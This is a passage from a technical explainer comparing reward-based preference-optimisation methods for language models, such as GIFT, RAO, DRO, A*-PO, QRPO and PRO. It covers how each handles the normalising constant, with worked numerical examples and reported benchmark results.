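UNA leaves the constant out and trains each implicit reward to equal the raw score. In the running example, this would require probabilities of 185%, 151%, 41% and 9%. A real dataset contains only a tiny share of the possible responses, so a policy might be able to meet such targets, but they would depend on the reward model's arbitrary offset. For example, adding 10 to every score would make training raise the probability of both good and bad responses.

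### GIFT standardises scores and implicit rewards

*GIFT* (Wang, 2025) combines UNA's squared loss with the sampling used in GRPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt from the current policy, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then raises or lowers each response's probability in proportion to the result, usually with a limit on the size of each update and a KL penalty.

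GIFT applies the same standardisation to the implicit rewards:

1. Sample $N$ responses to a prompt from the current policy. Wang mostly used 16.
2. Score each response with a reward model or a correctness check.
3. Compute each response's log-ratio, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is its implicit reward without beta.
4. Subtract the group average from the scores and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same to the log-ratios.
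5. Update the policy to reduce the average squared difference between the two standardised values.

Subtracting the average removes $Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation removes beta. GVPO also subtracts the average. Because of this step, GIFT still compares responses within a group, even though its loss has a separate term for each response.

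In the running example, the average score is 0.825 and the standard deviation is 1.20, so the standardised scores of A to D are 0.98, 0.81, -0.27 and -1.52. The loss is zero whenever the standardised log-ratios equal these values, which is true for many policies, including all three below.

| Policy with zero loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for $\beta = 100$ | 25.3% | 25.2% | 24.9% | 24.5% |
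| Optimal for $\beta = 1$ | 47.8% | 39.1% | 10.7% | 2.4% |
| Optimal for $\beta = 0.1$ | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GIFT fits the proportions between the gaps but not their absolute size. The A-D gap has to be 15 times the A-B gap, but both can be small or large. With only two responses, GIFT doesn't fit the proportions either, because the standardised scores are always 1 and -1. The pairs A-B and A-D then have identical targets, and the loss is zero as soon as the log-ratios are in the right order.

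Wang proves that the loss is zero only if, for each prompt, the policy is optimal for the RLHF objective with some positive beta. That beta equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by the standard deviation of the log-ratios. Wang describes it as adapting to each prompt, but the formula only measures how far the trained policy has moved. Wang acknowledges that the theory doesn't determine which of the optimal policies training will reach. The result probably depends on the learning rate and how long training runs, so developers can no longer set beta directly.

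The loss is also undefined at the start of training if the policy is identical to the reference, because every log-ratio is then zero and standardising them means dividing by a standard deviation of zero. Wang's proof assumes that varied scores guarantee varied log-ratios, which is false at this point. An implementation has to add a small constant to the denominator or handle the first step in some other way.

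The published gradient has another odd feature. For a response whose standardised score exceeds its standardised log-ratio by $d$, the update has the weight

$$\frac{2d}{s} - d^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the log-ratios. The first part moves the response towards its target. The second appears because the policy generates the responses, so it can also reduce its average loss by avoiding responses that fit badly. If $d = 1$ and $s = 5$, the weight is -0.6, and the update pushes down a response that should become more probable. Matrenok and colleagues leave out the equivalent term when they describe an online version of their own method, because it would narrow the policy to responses whose targets are easy to fit.

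Online sampling, not the loss itself, protects GIFT from likelihood displacement. The loss subtracts the group average, so it doesn't constrain the overall likelihood of a group's responses. But if probability moves to gibberish, gibberish appears in later groups, receives low scores and becomes less probable again.

### When all the scores are close

Dividing by the standard deviation makes training insensitive to the scale of the reward model's scores. This is convenient because REBEL's best setting varied by a factor of a million between reward models. But the division also removes the difference between prompts where the choice of response matters and prompts where it hardly does.

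Suppose a second prompt has four responses whose score gaps are a tenth as large as those among A to D. With a fixed beta of 1, the optimal policy would give them 27.9%, 27.4%, 24.0% and 20.7%, close to the 25% they started with. GIFT's standardised scores are the same for both prompts. If training also produces the same spread of log-ratios for both, the second prompt's responses end up at 47.8%, 39.1%, 10.7% and 2.4%, like the first's. This corresponds to a beta of 0.1 for the second prompt, so the penalty for leaving the reference policy is weakest where the score gaps are smallest. If gaps of that size are mostly reward-model error, GIFT trains on that error as strongly as it trains on the larger gaps in the first prompt.

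GRPO has the same weakness, but correctness checks limit it. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that when rewards are 0 or 1, the size of GRPO's update for a prompt is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight responses, the standard deviation is 0.33 when one is correct and 0.50 when four are. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and its corresponding values are 0.11 and 0.25. The division therefore gives lopsided groups more relative influence, but evenly split groups still have the most. *What Broke & Why* (2026) overstates the effect when it says that the formula "shouts loudest" about prompts that are almost decided. That is true of the numbers attached to individual responses, but not of the whole update.

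Without the division, GRPO's adjusted scores equal RLOO's up to a constant factor, and Sun and colleagues had already shown that RLOO is equivalent to online regression on score gaps.

Decimal scores have no such limit, because they can be arbitrarily close without being equal. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example from training language models to recommend items, where the reward for an item is the share of people who named it. If only one recommendation in a group succeeds, it gets the same standardised reward whether one person in 40 named the item or all 40 did. One run on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model diverged, with its KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A Qwen model with an added control on length trained normally, so the division doesn't always cause serious trouble.

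Standardisation is impossible when every score in a group is identical. Wang's theory excludes these prompts, and developers typically filter them out. This can discard a lot of data when the score only marks an answer right or wrong. Bay and Yearick estimate that, on a large collection of maths problems, 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. The filter does not remove groups with nearly identical scores, which are the main concern with a reward model. Subtracting each group's average but dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch would preserve the difference between prompts, and beta would still cancel.

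### GIFT's results against GRPO

Wang first compared GIFT and GRPO on school and competition maths, using models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. GIFT converged faster and had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model had higher training accuracy but lower test accuracy with GRPO than with GIFT. Wang also trained two newer Qwen models and tested them on harder competition problems, where GIFT did better overall than GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO.

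The experiments with a learned reward model are more relevant to DPO. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models against the Skywork reward model and reported these results:

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Response length | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 30.8 | 29.1 | 1,989 | 2.5 |
| 7B, GRPO | 35.3 | 38.3 | 2,203 | 3.2 |
| 7B, GIFT | 48.8 | 72.4 | 4,291 | 3.0 |
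| 32B, before training | 43.5 | 35.8 | 1,754 | 4.4 |
| 32B, GRPO | 53.1 | 60.8 | 2,369 | 7.7 |
| 32B, GIFT | 61.4 | 78.5 | 3,327 | 15.3 |

GIFT's lead on AlpacaEval is large even after correcting for length. But at 7B its responses were almost twice as long as GRPO's, and it had no lead on Arena-Hard's style-controlled measure. GIFT sums the log-ratios over all tokens, which Wang notes favours longer responses. To counter length bias in the reward model, Wang divided each score by the square root of the response's length. This penalises longer responses when scores are positive but favours them when scores are negative, because dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero.

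GIFT may also have moved further from the reference policy than GRPO did, because it has no fixed penalty for doing so. The final comparison doesn't control for this. Wang also didn't test GVPO or REBEL, which regress on scores without dividing by the spread, so the results don't show whether the gain came from standardising the implicit rewards.

### RAO links the constants of prompts that share a prefix

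*Reward Alignment Optimization* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAO, an offline method that uses a reward model to set an exact target probability for each response, then trains the policy towards those targets. RAO handles the normalising constants using a principle the paper calls prefix consistency, which links the constants of prompts that share a prefix.

Such links exist because language models write one token at a time. A prompt followed by the first token of a response is itself a longer prompt, with its own normalising constant. Write $Z(x,t)$ for the constant after token $t$. Then

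$$Z(x) = \sum_t \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t \mid x)\, Z(x,t), \qquad \pi^*(t \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t \mid x)\, \frac{Z(x,t)}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose A and B begin with "Yes" while C and D begin with "No". With $\beta = 1$, the constant is 6.72 after "Yes" and 1.01 after "No". Their average, 3.86, is the constant for the original prompt. The optimal policy raises the probability of "Yes" from 50% to 50% × 6.72 / 3.86, or 87%, which is the combined probability of A and B.

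At the end of a response there are no continuations left to average over, so the constant is $e^{r/\beta}$. Multiplying the ratios for all the tokens then gives $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, the correct factor for the whole response. These equations connect the constants but don't determine the first one, $Z(x)$, so a method still needs some way to set it. A single finished response doesn't determine the intermediate constants either, because each is an average over every possible continuation. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about using the final reward of one sampled response as a target for its earlier tokens.

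According to Li and colleagues, prefix consistency lets RAO separate differences in target reward from the bias terms, and use reward information across prompts as well as within them. This could be valuable because most other methods treat each prompt's constant as unrelated to the others. It would also require the reward model's scores to be comparable across prompts, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't ensure.

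Li and colleagues also say that RAO prevents the probabilities of preferred responses from falling. Matching the usual RLHF optimum can't guarantee this, because it lowers C's probability even though C is preferred to D. The guarantee therefore requires every preferred response, including mediocre ones like C, to have a target at least as high as its starting probability. Developers can choose such targets because RAO's target distribution is adjustable, but this leaves less probability for A and B. Li and colleagues report that RAO consistently outperformed existing direct alignment methods on several base models.

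### Learning or estimating the constant

Another option is to train a second network to predict $\beta \log Z(x)$ from the prompt. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, call this approach direct reward optimisation (DRO). Its loss for a single scored response is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{2}$$

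where $V(x)$ is the second network's output. They prove that the only solution is the optimal policy together with the true constant, provided that the data covers every response the reference policy could write.

With realistic data, $V$ can also settle at the wrong value. If each prompt has one response, setting $V(x)$ equal to that response's score gives zero loss without changing the policy. If a prompt has several responses and $V$ can take any value, the average error over the group minimises the loss. Substituting this average turns DRO into distillation on all the pairs, which again allows every response to become less probable. Only the need for the network to generalise across prompts prevents these outcomes. DRO did significantly better than KTO, which also uses individual responses, on UltraFeedback with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters.

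*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the constant from eight reference-policy samples per prompt before training. Estimation is much easier here because the rewards are 0 or 1, so no rare response can have an extreme score. The paper's method, A\*-PO, then needs only one new response per prompt at each training step. On the MATH500 benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 76.2% accuracy after 11.0 hours of training with A\*-PO, 74.6% after 14.7 hours with REBEL and 73.2% after 20.2 hours with GRPO. Accuracy was about equal on smaller models, so the main benefit is speed.

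However, A\*-PO doesn't really fit the optimal policy. Brantley and colleagues used a beta of 0.5 to estimate the constant and 0.001 to train. For a problem that the reference policy solves half the time, the estimated threshold is 0.72, but the correct threshold for a beta of 0.001 is 0.999. Fitting the target exactly with the estimated threshold would multiply a correct answer's probability by $e^{283}$. The estimate works more like the baseline in a policy-gradient method, which determines whether training raises or lowers a response's probability.

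The crudest solution is to use the same two targets for every pair. Cal-DPO, as summarised in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), adds two squared terms to DPO that pull the winner's log-ratio towards $1/(2\beta)$ and the loser's towards $-1/(2\beta)$. These terms directly resist likelihood displacement, but B gets a high target when paired with C and a low one when paired with A.

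### QRPO changes the reward so that the constant is known

Matrenok and colleagues avoid estimating the constant by replacing each score with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. A response that beats 90% of them gets 0.9. If scores rarely tie, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and the constant has an exact value:

$$Z_q = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

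Quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) uses a squared loss to fit each response's implicit reward to its quantile minus $\beta \log Z_q$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold $\beta \log Z_q$ is 0.77. Suppose the reference policy can write many other responses, and A to D beat 95%, 90%, 50% and 10% of them.

| Response | Score | Quantile | Target implicit reward | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
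| A | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 6.1 |
| B | 1.8 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 3.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.50 | -0.27 | 0.067 |
| D | -1.0 | 0.10 | -0.67 | 0.0012 |

The resulting policy roughly imitates sampling 11 responses from the reference policy and keeping the best. QRPO preserves the order of the scores, but the gap between two responses' rewards depends on how many of the reference policy's responses score between them. An excellent response and a good one get the same quantile if both outscore everything the reference policy writes. Developers can reshape the rewards by applying a further function to the quantile, and the constant can still be computed.

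QRPO shows when to expect likelihood displacement. At a beta of 0.1, responses in the top 23% by reward should become more probable. The share falls to 5% at 0.01 and 1% at 0.001. In one preference dataset, the chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. As expected, the chosen responses became more probable at a beta of 0.1, but both chosen and rejected responses became less probable at 0.01 and below. The best chat results came from a beta of 0.0003, where almost every training response should lose probability. This is further evidence that displacement isn't always harmful, though Matrenok and colleagues found that such runs improved quickly and then deteriorated sharply.

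They trained 225 models with each method, using the same reward model to supply scores or labels. REBEL ran for a single round, which makes it equivalent to distillation. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and, in the last row, the percentage of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
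| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO is first or tied for first in every row. REBEL, the only baseline that uses the size of the score gap, never clearly beats DPO and is well behind in two rows. QRPO's advantage in chat can't come from finely measured scores, because Matrenok and colleagues estimated each quantile from only one reference response on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference response, the quantile was 1 if the training response scored at least as high and 0 otherwise. Giving each response its own level seems to have helped more than measuring the gaps precisely.

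The scores may still have helped limit length bias, because the reward model's training had included a correction for it. On Magpie-Air, the implicit rewards of the Llama models trained with QRPO and REBEL showed little tendency to favour longer responses, while those of the DPO and SimPO models did. Matrenok and colleagues suspect that converting scores to labels loses the correction. However, QRPO's Llama model trained on UltraFeedback did give long answers, and its raw win rate of 65.6% was far above its length-controlled rate of 49.8%.

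### PRO splits the DPO loss in two

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, keep DPO's logistic function and look for the part of the loss that lets probabilities fall. Let $p$ be the chance that labellers prefer the first of two responses, with implicit rewards $a_1$ and $a_2$ and implicit gap $h = a_1 - a_2$. The average DPO loss for the pair can be rewritten as

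$$-\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(a_1 - a_2) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[-\log\sigma(h) - \log\sigma(-h)\Big]$$

The first term contains all the information from the labels. It is linear, so it splits into a separate part for each response. Each part needs only one number, so a rating or a thumbs-up can replace the comparison.

The second term is a regulariser that doesn't depend on the labels. It is lowest when the implicit gap between the two responses is zero, so minimising it shrinks that gap. In the full version of the loss, the regulariser compares every possible response with every other. DPO computes it only for the pairs in the dataset, so nothing in the loss links those responses to the others the policy can write. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination, and it allows likelihood displacement.

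Their method, PRO, approximates the full regulariser by treating all the responses outside the training example as one "hyper response", whose probability is whatever remains after subtracting the probabilities of the example responses. Any particular long response is so improbable that the hyper response starts with a probability of almost 100%. Its probability can hardly rise from there, so its implicit reward stays close to zero unless the policy begins to concentrate on the training responses. This gives PRO a reference point without requiring the value of $Z(x)$. If A's probability fell to a thousandth of its starting value, A's implicit reward would be about $6.9\beta$ below the hyper response's, and the regulariser would push A's probability back up.

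The regulariser has to be strong enough to counter the first term, because its pull levels off as the gap grows while the first term's push stays constant. If the push exceeds the maximum pull, the loss has no finite minimum and probabilities can again go to extremes. Large raw scores make this more likely, so developers who use a reward model need to scale the scores and the regulariser together. Unlike QRPO, PRO also has no exact target for a given score. Guo and colleagues report that PRO consistently outperformed existing methods with pairwise, binary and scalar feedback.
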